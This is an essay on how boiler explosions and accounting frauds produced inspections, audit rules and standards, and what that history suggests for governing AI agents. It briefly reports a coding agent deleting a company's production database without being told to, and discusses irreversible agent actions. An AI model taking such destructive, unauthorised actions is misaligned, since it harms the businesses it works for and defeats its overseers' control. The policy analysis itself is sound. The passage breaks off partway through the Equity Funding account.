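# How prominent technology and financial failures created new audits, legal duties and standards, and what this suggests for AI agents

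## What counts as a new oversight category

Governments, insurers and professional bodies sort risks into categories and give some categories their own rules and examiners. Boilers have inspectors, company accounts have auditors, and aircraft accidents have investigators. Several of these arrangements took shape in the years after a salient failure, meaning one that draws wide public and political attention, whatever its total harm. Other failures that were just as famous at the time left the rules largely unchanged.

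AI agents now raise the same issue. An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal with limited human supervision by acting through software tools or machines. A coding agent, for example, can read files, run programs and change a database to finish a job someone has given it.

In late April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses, according to *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026). When an agent does damage that nobody ordered, it could be treated as a cyber incident, a product defect, a control failure of the sort companies have with employees, or something that needs its own rules. As of August, the law had no tested answer on which of these applies, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *When Rogue AI Launches a Cyberattack, Who Is Legally Responsible?* (2026).

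If harm caused by an AI agent is treated as a cyber incident, the main American hacking law requires proof of intent, which is hard to establish when software acts alone, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*. If the harm is treated as a product defect, it is unclear whether the fault lies with the company that built the model or the business that deployed it.

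Comparing agents with employees suggests using internal controls, an organisation's procedures for preventing or detecting error, fraud or unauthorised action. On this view, the problem is that somebody gave the software wide access and nobody checked what it did. Brinsa tends towards this view and cites Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, who refuses to treat agents as independent actors.

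*Regulating AI Agents* (2026) argues that AI agents are hard for people to supervise because they work at superhuman speed and scale, sometimes in groups, and that an emergency stop or a rollback may not help once an agent has taken an irreversible action. These problems are a reason to think existing oversight tools fit agents badly, but whether a new category would fit better depends on what it would consist of.

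### Audits, duties and standards

Several different instruments can cover the same risk, such as fire in a rented flat. A technical body may publish a standard for smoke alarms that specifies how loud and sensitive they should be and how far from the wall they should sit. A standard is a written technical or procedural specification, and it is voluntary unless a law or a contract makes it binding. A legislature may place a legal duty on landlords to fit a working alarm and fine those who don't. A legal duty is an act that the law requires of a named party, with a consequence for failing to do it. The person or organisation on whom the duty falls, here the landlord, is the duty-holder.

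Suppose the landlord is a large housing company whose caretakers test the alarms every month and sign a logbook. The monthly test is an internal control. If the company sends someone from another department to check whether the logbook is accurate, that check is an audit, which is an examination of whether a claim or a control meets stated criteria, carried out by someone who did not do the work. Fire safety becomes an audit category if housing auditors always examine it separately from damp and wiring, with its own criteria and methods. Auditors may do this because a rule requires it or because it is customary.

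Each of these instruments can exist without the others. A landlord can buy alarms that meet the standard even where no law requires them, and a law can require "a working alarm" without mentioning any standard.

An audit can be internal and still count. The European Union Agency for Railways gives the formal definition, which calls for a "systematic, independent and documented process". Independent here means that the auditors are not responsible for what they audit. The International Organization for Standardization's *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026) distinguishes internal audits from those that a customer carries out on a supplier and from those done for certification or because a statute requires them. The criteria can be a company's own policy, a published standard or the law, so two auditors can examine the same alarms, one checking compliance with company policy and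 the other with a legal duty.

The existence of an audit standard does not show that anyone is regulating, though people outside the field often assume it does. Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2024) make this point about AI in *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards*. They see a growing number of inconsistent standards that quickly become outdated, and they want a standing body, as accounting has, to keep audit methods current.

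### Five tests

A distinct governance category is a kind of risk with its own definition, responsible party, required records, examiner and consequence. That gives five tests:

1. A written definition settles which events are in and which are out.
2. The law names a duty-holder.
3. The duty-holder must make or keep particular records.
4. A recognised examiner looks into the matter.
5. Failing to do the duty has a consequence.

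Aircraft accidents easily qualify as an oversight category. The American rule, eCFR's *Notification and Reporting of Aircraft Accidents or Incidents and Overdue Aircraft*, counts an event as an accident if anyone dies or is seriously injured, or the aircraft is substantially damaged, between the time the first person boards intending to fly and the time everyone has got off. Its definitions leave little to judgement. Dented skin on the fuselage is not substantial damage, and a broken finger is not normally a serious injury. An injury is serious if it requires more than 48 hours in hospital, provided the stay begins within seven days of the injury.

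The duties fall on the operator, meaning whoever causes or authorises the flight. The operator must immediately notify the nearest office of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal accident investigator, and file a written report within ten days of an accident. The operator must also preserve the wreckage, the flight and voice recordings and the maintenance records until the board takes custody of them or releases them, and must keep internal memoranda about the event.

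The examiner for civil aircraft accidents is the NTSB, which must investigate each one under the U.S. Code's *Civil aircraft accident investigations*. ICAO's *Aircraft Accident and Incident Investigation* (2024), the United Nations aviation agency's annex on the subject, requires every state to have an independent investigating authority, separate from its aviation authorities. Because of this separation, a report to the Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates flying in the United States, does not automatically satisfy the duty to notify the NTSB, as Antonecchia (2010) warned operators in a law firm newsletter. IFALPA's *ICAO Annex 13 at a Glance* (2026), a summary from the airline pilots' federation, lists the investigators' timetable as a preliminary report within 30 days and a final one within 12 months.

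The consequence for a violation is surprisingly weak. The U.S. Code's *Aviation penalties* sets a civil penalty of at most $1,000, though each day of a continuing violation counts separately, and the Code's *Aviation enforcement* lets the NTSB sue in federal court. A $1,000 penalty is trivial for an airline, but the category still passes the test because the test is whether a consequence exists. A weak consequence can be part of a system that works well for other reasons.

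The operator is penalized for failing to report or to preserve evidence, not for the crash itself. ICAO makes prevention the sole objective of an investigation and rules out apportioning blame or liability, which courts handle separately. Debates about AI agents often confuse reporting duties with liability, so a question about who must report an incident, and to whom, gets an answer about who should pay. A government could settle either question without settling the other.

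Accident investigators try to find out what happened rather than check against a list of criteria, so their work isn't an audit. A distinct governance category can therefore exist without auditors.

A new item on an existing checklist is harder to classify. For example, an auditor who already examines a company's information security might add a check for whether any AI agent can delete customer data without a person's approval. That item is only loosely defined. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026) finds no consensus on what an agent is, only common features such as some independent planning and action over several steps, so two auditors could easily disagree about whether a given program counts.

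Adding a line about AI agents to an existing audit might meet one of the five tests for a new oversight category, and only while this auditor keeps asking about them. That test is records, since the auditor will probably want a list of the agents and what each one is allowed to access. The company is responsible for agents just as it is for passwords and door locks, and if the whole audit is voluntary, there is no legal duty-holder. The examiner is the same person with the same training. The consequence is also the same as for any other problem the audit uncovers, which is a finding in the report or, at worst, a lost certificate.

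The case is hard because checklist lines grow. If a line becomes a chapter with its own criteria and methods, and auditors generally come to examine it separately, it is an audit category. It becomes a distinct governance category only when a law names somebody who must act and attaches a consequence. Many lines grow without reaching that point. For example, the main change in the 2026 edition of ISO's auditing guidelines is fuller guidance on auditing remotely, including at virtual locations, which places no new legal duty on the companies being audited.

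### What can follow a failure

After a prominent failure, officials who decide to act can create a new category, extend an old one, or enforce existing rules more strictly. The five tests help to tell these apart. In a new category, all five parts are purpose-built. An extension changes one or two parts and reuses the rest. Stricter enforcement changes only how often inspectors visit or how readily prosecutors bring cases, leaving all five parts as they were.

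Existing aviation oversight has been extended many times. In January 2010, the NTSB's *Notification and Reporting of Aircraft Accidents or Incidents and Overdue Aircraft* (2010) amended the list of events that operators must report at once. The rule took effect that March and, by Antonecchia's count, added or amended six subsections. The current list has twelve numbered entries, including in-flight fire and the loss of more than half of a cockpit's electronic displays. Operators still report these events to the NTSB, as they did before the rule changed.

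The older definition of an aircraft accident covers a period that begins when somebody boards, which doesn't work for drones because nobody boards them. The American rule in the eCFR therefore covers the period from when a drone's system is activated for flight until it is switched off at the end of the mission. Damage to the aircraft alone counts only if the drone holds an airworthiness certificate. ICAO revised its own definition to include unmanned aircraft in 2010, and its 2024 edition applies the investigation rules from 26 November 2026 to remotely piloted aircraft that hold the relevant certificate or whose operators hold the relevant authorisation. The definition of an accident has changed, but investigators are still independent and their purpose is still prevention, so drones fit within the existing oversight category.

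The American administration prefers stricter use of existing law for AI. Stanciuc reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead AI adviser, argue that existing liability law works better than new rules. This approach is attractive because liability law needs no new agency, and a developer who expects to pay for damage has a reason to prevent it.

Enforcement works only where an existing rule covers the event. In Stanciuc's report, Gabriel Weil, who teaches law at the University of Houston, warns of a legal gap in which an agent might do something that would be criminal if a person did it, yet existing law might hold nobody liable. Hawthorne, in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, raises a related doubt about negligence, the ordinary legal ground for making someone pay for carelessness. If reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk that an agent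 harms outsiders, the agent may still cause harm even when the company has been careful. If Weil is right about the gap, tougher prosecutors won't close it, and the choice is between extending an existing rule and writing a new one.

### Before the rule is not the same as behind it

A rule that follows a failure is not always caused by it. Banking regulators use "operational risk" to mean losses from things like fraud, system breakdowns and human error, and people commonly trace the category to Nicholas Leeson, the trader whose losses destroyed Barings bank in 1995. Power (2003) disputes this in *The Invention of Operational Risk*. The Basel Committee, the international body of banking supervisors, was already re-examining its 1988 guidance, and in his account Barings was "marshalled to construct a 'history'" for a discussion well under way.

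Barings may still have made a difference, because a scandal can speed up a draft or win over its opponents without having started it. Testing this requires comparing the text that existed before the failure with later drafts, and checking whether the changes relate to what went wrong. An official's speech citing the disaster as the reason for a law is weaker evidence, since a minister trying to pass a bill will choose the most vivid example available.

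AI agents may soon be another case. In January 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) was already seeking advice on agent security through its *CAISI Issues Request for Information About Securing AI Agent Systems*. The deadline was 9 March, according to *Mitigating Risks of AI Agent Systems* (2026) from the American National Standards Institute (ANSI). By 18 February NIST had launched a programme of standards work on agents, which included research on their security and identity, according to ANSI's *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026). PocketOS lost its database in April, and the better-known incidents came to light that summer. If a standard appears in 2027, anyone who looks only at events from June 2026 onward will conclude that the incidents produced it, although the standards work began before them.

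The choice of cases can mislead as badly as the order of events. Suppose, hypothetically, that 200 failures made the front pages over a century and 10 were followed by a new oversight category within five years. In a book about those 10, reform would follow failure every time, although the true rate was 5 per cent. To tell whether the failures made a difference, we would also need to know how often new categories appeared over five years in comparable industries without a spectacular failure. If that rate was also 5 per cent, the failures made no visible difference. The book would also leave out categories that developed quietly, without a related disaster.

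A researcher can't avoid this problem simply by collecting more cases labelled with the category's name. Power argues that making operational risk a separate category let people go back and describe Barings, and a similar scandal at the Japanese bank Daiwa, as operational risk failures. Anyone who now searches for such failures will find Barings near the top of the list because the people who built the category put it there.

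## Steam boiler explosions, inspection and the boiler code

A steam boiler is a closed metal vessel in which a fire turns water into steam. It bursts when the pressure rises too high or the metal becomes too weak to hold it. Boilers on American steamboats had both problems, and in 1838 Congress made them the subject of the first federal safety regulation in the United States. Congress rewrote the law in 1852 and 1871, which makes it possible to compare inspection laws that differ mainly in their details.

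Crews often raised the pressure on purpose. A safety valve opens when the steam pushes hard enough to lift the weight that holds it shut, and crews added weight whenever they didn't want another boat to beat them, according to a letter in Scientific American's *The New Steamboat Law at the West*. Low water was another cause of explosions. On early boats the main drive shaft powered the pump that fed the boiler, so the pump stopped when the boat stopped, while the crew kept the fire going to save time at departure. As the water level fell, the fire heated and weakened iron that no longer had water behind it. *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994) gives this as the reason most explosions happened at or near docks.

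Passengers could not see the water level, the thickness of the boiler plates or the quality of the iron, and a fast boat looked like a good one even if its speed came from a weighted safety valve. Many engineers knew little more, since some had served apprenticeships of only three months.

### The Treasury's experiments and the Act of 1838

The first deadly explosion on an American steamboat came in 1816. Over the next three decades, 185 steamboats blew up on western rivers and 45 elsewhere, according to *The Future Of An Explosion* in Invention & Technology. Alabama and several other states passed inspection laws from 1826, but each state's law applied only to travel within its borders. Congress had wider powers over navigation, which the Supreme Court confirmed in 1824. That year a boiler on the *Aetna* exploded in New York harbour and killed 13 people, and a bill on high-pressure boilers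 failed in the House of Representatives.

In February 1830 the steamboat *Helen McGregor* exploded at Memphis and killed perhaps 60 people. The House asked the Treasury Secretary, Samuel Ingham, to investigate, but steamboat owners refused to talk to his investigators. He then read in a newspaper that the Franklin Institute, a Philadelphia society for applied science, was already studying the problem but couldn't afford experiments. Ingham agreed to pay for them, at an estimated cost of $1,500. This was the first time the federal government had funded private research.

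The Institute's team injected water into a hot boiler and found that the pressure fell, and fell further the more water they added. This contradicted many engineers' belief that water hitting overheated metal flashed into steam and burst the boiler. The team also took boilers to an abandoned quarry and burst one by raising the pressure slowly, although rivermen thought only a sudden jump in pressure could cause an explosion. They also showed that water did not break down into explosive hydrogen inside a boiler. A second group measured how iron and copper lose strength when heated. The reports of 1836 and 1837 recommended inspections, minimum standards for equipment and crews, and penalties.

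The Senate passed a steamboat bill in January 1838, but the House would not take it up. On 25 April the *Moselle* exploded near Cincinnati, killing 151 people according to Langlois and colleagues, and by 7 July the bill was law. The disaster seems to have changed minds in the House, but the policy did not originate with it, since the research and the Senate's bill both came earlier.

The U.S. Congress's *Act to provide for the better security of the lives of passengers* required owners to have boilers inspected every six months. The owner had to give one copy of the inspector's certificate to the customs officer who licensed the boat and post another on board for the public to see. The penalty for operating without a licence was $500, half of which went to whoever reported the violation. A crew member whose negligence killed someone on board faced up to ten years' hard labour.

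The Act also made an explosion prima facie evidence of negligence, which is enough to prove negligence unless the other side rebuts it. Normally an injured passenger would have to prove that the owner or crew had been careless, which was difficult if the boiler had sunk. Under the Act, the owner had to prove that neither had been careless. An owner who could show proper care would still win, so the Act did not impose liability without fault.

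On paper, the Act of 1838 meets all five tests for a distinct governance category, yet historians generally regard it as a failure. The tests can show that such a category exists but not whether it works.

### Why the first inspections failed

A federal judge appointed the inspectors at the owner's request, and the owner paid each of them $5 per inspection. These fees were an inspector's only income from the work, so a strict inspector risked losing business. Langlois and colleagues say the inspections were often perfunctory when they were not fraudulent. The Act sensibly barred anyone with a financial interest in making engines or boilers from inspecting them, but this excluded many of the people who understood them.

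Even honest inspectors had little basis for their judgments. They had to give an opinion on whether the boilers were "sound and fit for use", but the Act set no pressure limit and prescribed no test, and looking at a boiler reveals very little about whether it will withstand pressure. The owner had to deliver a certificate to the customs officer, but the Act did not instruct anyone to refuse a licence if the inspector's opinion was unfavourable.

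The negligence rule did less to make up for this than it should have, because few people sued and owners therefore had less financial reason to prevent explosions. Langlois and colleagues attribute the lack of lawsuits partly to attitudes towards suing at the time and partly to many owners having too little money to be worth suing.

### What Congress changed in 1852

In August 1852 the U.S. Congress passed an act that required inspectors to test each boiler once a year by filling it with water and pumping up the pressure, instead of relying on their own opinion. Water under pressure stores far less energy than steam, so a weak boiler tends to leak or crack during the test instead of exploding. The Act set a maximum working pressure of 110 pounds per square inch for a new high-pressure boiler 42 inches across, made of good iron a quarter of an inch thick. Inspectors rated other high-pressure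 boilers by comparing their strength with that one. The test pressure had to be one and a half times the working pressure, so a boiler rated at 110 pounds had to hold 165.

Inspectors now received salaries, from $200 a year in Vermont to $2,000 in New York and New Orleans. Owners still paid $20 to $35 a year for each boat, but the money went to the customs collector, and an inspector who accepted any other fee lost his post. The President appointed nine supervising inspectors, who oversaw the local boards and tried to keep their decisions consistent. Inspectors could also put one safety valve beyond the crew's reach.

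Engineers and pilots needed a licence, which they had to renew each year and could lose for negligence. When a boiler flue collapsed on the *Reindeer* in 1854 and killed 38 people, the inspectors blamed the engineer and revoked his licence, according to the official report reproduced in US Deadly Events' *1854 — March 13, steamboat Reindeer boiler flue collapse*. The engineer died of his injuries before anyone could prosecute him. Captains and mates needed no licence, so inspectors had no power over them. According to a letter in Scientific American's *The Recent Steamboat Explosions*, the inspectors could punish only the engineer after a later accident on another boat, although the captain and mate also faced manslaughter proceedings.

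The new service had its own problems. A letter in Scientific American's *The New Steamboat Law* complained that a new administration had replaced capable supervisors with men who could not have stopped a steamboat's engines. The Treasury also introduced the Evans safety guard, a controversial device that *The Practical Engineers' Rebellion* (Bernhardt, 2008) treats as a failure of scientific technology.

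It is unclear whether Congress ended the negligence rule in 1852. The Act of that year contains no express repeal, only a general clause cancelling earlier provisions inconsistent with it, and Congress did not expressly repeal the 1838 Act until 1871. Langlois and colleagues, however, write that Congress removed the rule in 1852 at the owners' urging.

### Did the 1852 Act save lives?

Langlois and colleagues combined records of explosions on the western rivers with estimates of traffic, so their figures account for the large growth in travel. The averages below come from their yearly rates. A person-mile is one passenger or crew member travelling one mile.

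| Period | Explosions per billion person-miles | Deaths per billion person-miles |
|---|---|---|
| 1831–1838, before the first Act | 19.5 | 208 |
| 1839–1846, after it | 9.7 | 74 |
| 1845–1852, before the second Act | 8.7 | 96 |
| 1853–1860, after it | 2.3 | 28 |

Deaths fell by about 70 per cent after the 1852 Act, but the Act was probably not the only cause, because boilers were already getting safer. Deaths also fell by more than 60 per cent after the 1838 Act, which hardly anyone thinks accomplished much. In the years before 1852, boats adopted better water gauges, stronger boiler ends and a separate "doctor" pump that kept feeding the boiler while they were docked. In 1849 the Patent Office printed 10,000 copies of a report with long extracts from the Franklin Institute's findings, which had first appeared in an edition of only 500.

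To separate the effect of the laws from the underlying trend, Langlois and colleagues estimated how explosion rates changed with time, the age of the fleet and crowding, then checked whether the years after each Act stood out. The years after the 1838 Act did not, but after the 1852 Act explosions were about 65 per cent below the expected level. The effect disappeared when they moved the start of the law to 1848 or 1850, and was weaker when they moved it to 1854 or 1856. This is fairly good evidence that something changed around the time of the Act, and the pressure test is the most likely explanation. However, the evidence comes from 36 yearly figures for one river system, and this method can't distinguish the Act's effect from that of anything else that began in 1853.

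They project that without the law there would have been 9.5 explosions per billion person-miles in 1853 and 3.7 in 1860. The actual figure was 2.2 in both years. On these numbers, the Act mostly brought forward improvements that were already on their way, though doing so still saved lives.

The death counts are less reliable than the explosion counts, because an explosion on one crowded boat can account for much of a year's total. Sources also disagree. An encyclopedia entry, *Steamboat Act of 1852*, reports more than 700 deaths from boiler explosions in the eight months before the Act, while Langlois and colleagues' rates imply about 240 on the western rivers in all of 1852. Scientific American's *Loss of Life by Steamboats in 1860* attributes only 80 of that year's 474 steamboat deaths to explosions, though it then adds a further explosion.

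Langlois and colleagues were responding to the historian John Burke, who had described an unregulated system that kept failing until federal regulation rescued it. Their figures undermine his claim that the unregulated system was failing, but support his claim about federal regulation in the case of the 1852 law. The researchers also suggest that federal research may have done more for safety than federal rules. This is plausible, but they did not test it, because their model has no measure of research.

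### The *Sultana* and the Act of 1871

On 27 April 1865 the boilers of the *Sultana* exploded near Memphis. The boat was carrying more than 2,400 people, most of them Union soldiers just released from Confederate prison camps, and estimates of the dead range from about 1,300 to 1,900. It remains the deadliest maritime disaster in American history. The boat was far over capacity and had a badly repaired boiler. The 1852 Act already prohibited both, so stricter rules would not have helped much.

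Congress passed another steamboat safety act in 1866 and rewrote the whole law in February 1871, almost six years after the *Sultana*. The 1871 *Act to provide for the better Security of Life* put a supervising inspector-general in charge of the inspection service and let the board of supervising inspectors make rules that had the force of law once the Treasury Secretary approved them. It extended inspection to ferries, tugs and canal boats, most of which the 1852 Act had left out, and required captains and chief mates to hold licences. Owners and inspectors whose fraud or connivance led to a death could now go to prison for manslaughter.

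The Act also required each boiler to have an instrument that recorded every time the steam pressure went over the limit, and the highest pressure it reached. Inspectors had to secure the instrument so that the crew could not touch it. Before this, inspectors relied largely on crews to tell them how hard a boiler had been driven.

### Insurers and factory boilers

Congress's powers over navigation didn't cover factory boilers, and most states didn't regulate them. Insurers filled part of the gap. The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, the first American insurer to specialise in boilers, opened in 1866. Because an insurer has to pay for an explosion, it has a reason to inspect the boiler properly, even though the factory owner is its customer. The inspectors of 1838 also depended on owners for their income, but they lost nothing when a boiler they had approved blew up.

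Some governments came to rely on these private inspections. In Philadelphia, a statute authorised the Hartford company to certify boilers and told the city's chief inspector to accept its certificates. When a boiler that the company had inspected exploded and killed a child, the parents sued. In *Bradley and Wife v. Hartford Steam-Boiler Inspection & Ins. Co* (1883), the federal circuit court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania held that the company was liable for damage resulting from a negligent inspection and a false certificate. The parents had to prove their case without the help that the 1838 rule gave steamboat passengers. A certificate didn't fully protect owners either. In the steamboat case *Swarthout v. New Jersey Steamboat Co*, the court treated the federal inspector's certificate as evidence that other experts could contradict.

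Insurance covered only the boilers whose owners bought it. The Hartford company counted 365 boiler explosions across the country in 1897. We can't tell from that total whether the average boiler was becoming safer or more dangerous, because the number of boilers was growing quickly.

### From a shoe factory to a national code

In March 1905 the R. B. Grover shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, shut down its new boiler for maintenance and went back to its old one, according to the New England Historical Society. At 7:50 a.m. on 20 March the old boiler exploded and tore up through the four-storey building, and the roof and floors collapsed on one another. The City of Brockton's *The Grover Disaster* (2018) recounts that more than 400 people worked there, and that many who survived the blast were trapped under timbers and machinery when the wreckage caught fire. Dozens died. *The Brockton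 Boiler Explosion* (2010), which reprints an April 1905 account from the Hartford company's magazine, describes a country in shock.

Another industrial boiler exploded in Massachusetts the following year, and in 1907 the state set up a Board of Boiler Rules that could issue binding rules. The link with the Grover explosion is reasonably strong, since the law came soon afterwards in the same state and dealt with the same hazard. The rules did not end explosions. In December 1910 a boiler explosion at an ice company near Pittsfield killed 17 people, but state boiler inspectors were investigating by the next day, according to newspaper reports in US Deadly Events' *1910 — Dec 29, Boiler explosion, Morewood Lake Ice Company*.

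If every state had written its own rules, a boiler built legally in one might have been illegal in the next. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME), a private professional body, therefore drew up a common code, despite objections from some manufacturers and railway managers. The first edition is dated 1914 but came out in 1915. The Grover explosion explains this code less well than it explains the Massachusetts rules, because the code came out ten years after the explosion and manufacturers who sold across state lines had a commercial reason to want uniform rules.

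ASME's code became binding only where a state adopted a law or regulation requiring boilers to comply with it. The state then placed a duty on owners or manufacturers, gave an inspector legal authority, and set a penalty, which ASME couldn't do itself. This arrangement lets engineers revise technical rules, such as the required thickness of a plate, without a legislature having to debate them. It also means that a private body, some of whose members work for the industry, writes much of what becomes law.

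States could choose whether to adopt the code, and some took a very long time. South Carolina did not pass its boiler safety act until 2005, a century after the Grover explosion. That year, the bulletin of the National Board, the boiler inspectors' organisation, carried an article explaining the delay.

### The boiler analogy for AI law

Leveson (1994) compared steam engines with software in *High-Pressure Steam Engines and Computer Software* to discuss the dangers of putting computers in control of hazardous systems. *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* (2026), a Note in the Washington University Law Review, applies the history to AI law, particularly California's S.B. 1047. That bill, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required risk assessments and a shutdown capability for AI models that cost more than $100 million and took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to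 train.

The Note uses the failure of the 1838 steamboat Act to argue against vague requirements, the 1852 Act to argue for detailed ones, and the 1871 Act to argue for a central regulator with technical expertise. It adds that Congress eventually regulated how people used steamboats as well as how they built them, and that AI law should cover both too.

The evidence is strongest for detailed requirements, because explosions fell below trend after 1852 but not after 1838. There is much less evidence for a central regulator. Langlois and colleagues' figures stop in 1860, so they cannot show whether the 1871 Act reduced explosions, and the improvement they show came under local boards with regional supervisors.

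The Note also faults S.B. 1047 for leaving technical details to a state agency and a board, and compares this with the vagueness of the 1838 law. The comparison is unfair to the bill, because the 1871 Act, which the Note admires, also left many details to a board. The problem in 1838 was that each inspector decided alone what counted as safe, without common rules.

Writing the details into the statute may suit AI less well than it suited boilers. Congress set its 110-pound standard in 1852 and repeated it in 1871, because the basic design of a steamboat boiler changed slowly. The Note cites a projection that the cost of a 10²⁶-operation training run would fall from about $155 million in 2024 to $31 million by 2029, which would put such a model below the bill's cost threshold. The ASME approach, in which engineers keep revising a code and governments make it binding, looks better suited to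 a technology that changes this fast.

More fundamentally, inspectors could measure the pressure that made boilers burst. A boiler that held 165 pounds in the test would probably hold 110 in service. The amount of computing used to train an AI model is a much poorer guide to what it will do, and an agent's behaviour also depends on its instructions and the tools and data it can access. An agent that handles a test task safely could still delete a customer's database if somebody gives it different permissions.

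Other parts of the steamboat laws are easier to apply to AI agents because they don't depend on that kind of test. A regulator could require an agent's operator to keep a log that neither the operator nor the agent can alter, as Congress required for steam pressure in 1871. It could also stop AI developers from choosing and paying their own examiners, an arrangement that did much damage after 1838.

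## Accounting frauds and what auditors must examine

American companies choose and pay their own auditors, much as steamboat owners paid their boiler inspectors under the Act of 1838. A financial auditor gives an opinion on whether a company's accounts fairly show what it owns, owes and has earned. Investors and lenders rely on that opinion because they can't examine the business themselves. Auditors work mostly from samples because checking every transaction at a large company would cost too much.

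Three episodes get most of the credit for changing what auditors examine. After the McKesson & Robbins fraud of 1938, auditors had to look at goods as well as the records of them. The Equity Funding fraud of 1973 drew attention to computer records. After Enron and WorldCom, Congress required auditors to examine the internal controls behind a public company's accounts and give a separate opinion on those controls.

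### McKesson & Robbins

The 1937 accounts of McKesson & Robbins, a drug company listed on the New York Stock Exchange, showed assets of more than $87 million, of which about $19 million did not exist. According to findings by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal stock market regulator, reprinted in its *Accounting Series Releases* (1968), the false assets were $10 million of inventory, $9 million of receivables (money that customers owed) and $75,000 in the bank. The company's president, Frank Donald Coster, was really Philip Musica, who had a record of commercial fraud under his own name. Three of his brothers helped him, also under false names. One was assistant treasurer, one ran the warehouse, and one managed dummy firms from outside the company.

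On paper, the company bought crude drugs from five Canadian suppliers, which stored them until a sales agent sold them abroad. A Montreal bank supposedly paid the suppliers and collected from the customers. The suppliers, the agent and the bank were either fictitious or fronts for Musica. The foreign customers were real businesses, but they had not bought the drugs. In 1937 alone, the scheme recorded $18.2 million of fictitious sales and $1.8 million of fictitious gross profit.

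Price Waterhouse audited Musica's companies for 14 years, and its staff did a good deal of checking. The American Institute of Accountants (1939), the profession's national body, described their work in a confidential letter to its members. The auditors compared the inventory lists with the stock records, and the prices with invoices and trade journals. Company officials signed certificates of quantity. The auditors' offices also directly received letters in the Canadian suppliers' names confirming what the suppliers were holding, but these were forged.

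The auditors did not look at the goods or write to the customers. Price Waterhouse had agreed to leave out both steps when it took on the audit in 1924, according to *McKesson & Robbins* (Baxter, 1999). The auditors later suggested writing to customers, but Musica asked them not to. The auditors thought it unnecessary anyway, because the foreign accounts showed prompt payment and the sales agent had guaranteed the company against losses of up to $900,000.

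The auditors also spent little time on the part of the business where the fraud was. According to the SEC, the rest of the company, mostly wholesale drug houses, held about 70 per cent of the reported assets but took 97 per cent of the auditors' time. The 1937 audit took 21,000 hours, so the auditors spent about 630 hours on the units with the false assets.

### Counting stock and writing to customers

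The fraud came to light in December 1938, and the SEC began hearings in January. In its March letter, the Institute passed on the questions the SEC's lawyers kept asking, including whether auditors should spot-check inventory and write to customers. On 9 May 1939, two weeks after the hearings ended and 19 months before the SEC published its conclusions, the Institute's council adopted new procedures for both.

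The final text, from October, is the first statement in the American Institute of Accountants' *Statements on auditing procedure, no. 1-24* (1948). If inventory was a material part of the accounts, an auditor now had to attend the stock-taking "wherever practicable and reasonable", watch how staff did it and ask questions. The auditor could also ask for test counts. If receivables were a significant share of the assets, the auditor had to confirm them directly with the supposed debtors.

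In its statement, the Institute described existing methods as sufficient with very few exceptions, attributed the change to widespread public demand, and warned that the extra work would cost businesses money. It also insisted that auditors are not experts in materials. An auditor who can count drums of a crude drug can't necessarily tell whether the contents are good.

There is a strong case that the scandal caused this change. Some accountants had already been attending stock-takings and writing to debtors, but the profession had treated these checks as optional. Both became normal procedure within five months of the exposure, and they correspond to the two things that had gone wrong. The hearings probably mattered as much as the fraud, because the profession could see what the SEC might impose if accountants did nothing.

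The new inventory rule might not have stopped Musica. Until 1935 his imaginary drugs were supposedly at the company's own plant in Bridgeport, Connecticut, where an auditor who asked to see them would have found nothing. After that they were supposedly held by outside custodians in Canada, and for such goods the new procedures still accepted written confirmation, which Musica had forged. The procedures did call for further inquiries if the amount was significant, and these goods made up more than a fifth of the company's inventory. Writing to the supposed customers looks like the better safeguard, because they were real companies that had bought nothing, and some would presumably have said so.

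The SEC concluded in December 1940 that the audits had largely conformed to what accountants then considered mandatory. It blamed the failure on how Price Waterhouse had done the work, finding that the firm had shown too little vigilance and curiosity about odd details over 14 years. The firm argued that no audit could be expected to catch a president who conspired with key employees, and that such cases were too rare to justify the expense of guarding against them. The SEC replied that finding gross overstatements was a major purpose of an audit, whoever caused them.

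It also rejected the idea that auditors should have checked every transaction, because the same staff would only have read more forged documents. I find this the most useful point in the findings, and it applies to any audit that relies on records. Reading more records adds little if the person under suspicion can forge as many as the auditor asks for, while evidence from outside the company is much harder to fake.

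The SEC considered prescribing audit steps by regulation but decided against it because the profession had already acted. Time's *After McKesson's* had called accountants' functions "virtually unregulated by law", and accountants still largely chose their own methods. But an accountant who fell short could lose the right to practise before the SEC.

The SEC wanted to change how companies appointed auditors. At McKesson & Robbins, Musica or the comptroller had hired them by letter, and the directors generally did not see the auditors' full report. The SEC proposed that shareholders elect the auditors, and that a committee of directors who were not company officers nominate them and settle the terms of their work. Congress required a version of that committee 62 years later.

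### Equity Funding

Equity Funding Corporation of America sold a package of mutual fund shares and life insurance. The accountants' institute, by then called the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), gives an example in its *Report of the Special Committee on Equity Funding* (1975). A customer bought $1,000 of fund shares, borrowed $400 against them, and used the loan to pay the first year's insurance premium. The plan paid off if the shares earned more than the loan cost.

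The fraud seems to have begun by 1964, the year the company went public. Staff added false entries to the ledger for customers' loans and matching entries for commission income, which raised the reported profit and so the share price. Grosman (1976), one of the Touche Ross auditors the court appointed after the company went bankrupt, reports in *How to audit a known fraud* that in the early years the scheme took one entry a month or a quarter and no computer.

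In 1969 the conspirators began inventing insurance policies and selling them to reinsurers, companies that take over risks from other insurers. A reinsurer paid about 180 per cent of a policy's first-year premium, and Equity Funding's insurance subsidiary kept the premium itself as part of that sum. Since no customer had paid the premium on a fake policy, a policy with a $100 premium brought in about $80 in cash. From the second year, the subsidiary had to pass on to the reinsurer a share of the premiums its imaginary customer was supposedly paying. Flory and Cooper (1976), in *Equity Funding*, put that share at about 90 per cent, or $90 a year on this policy.

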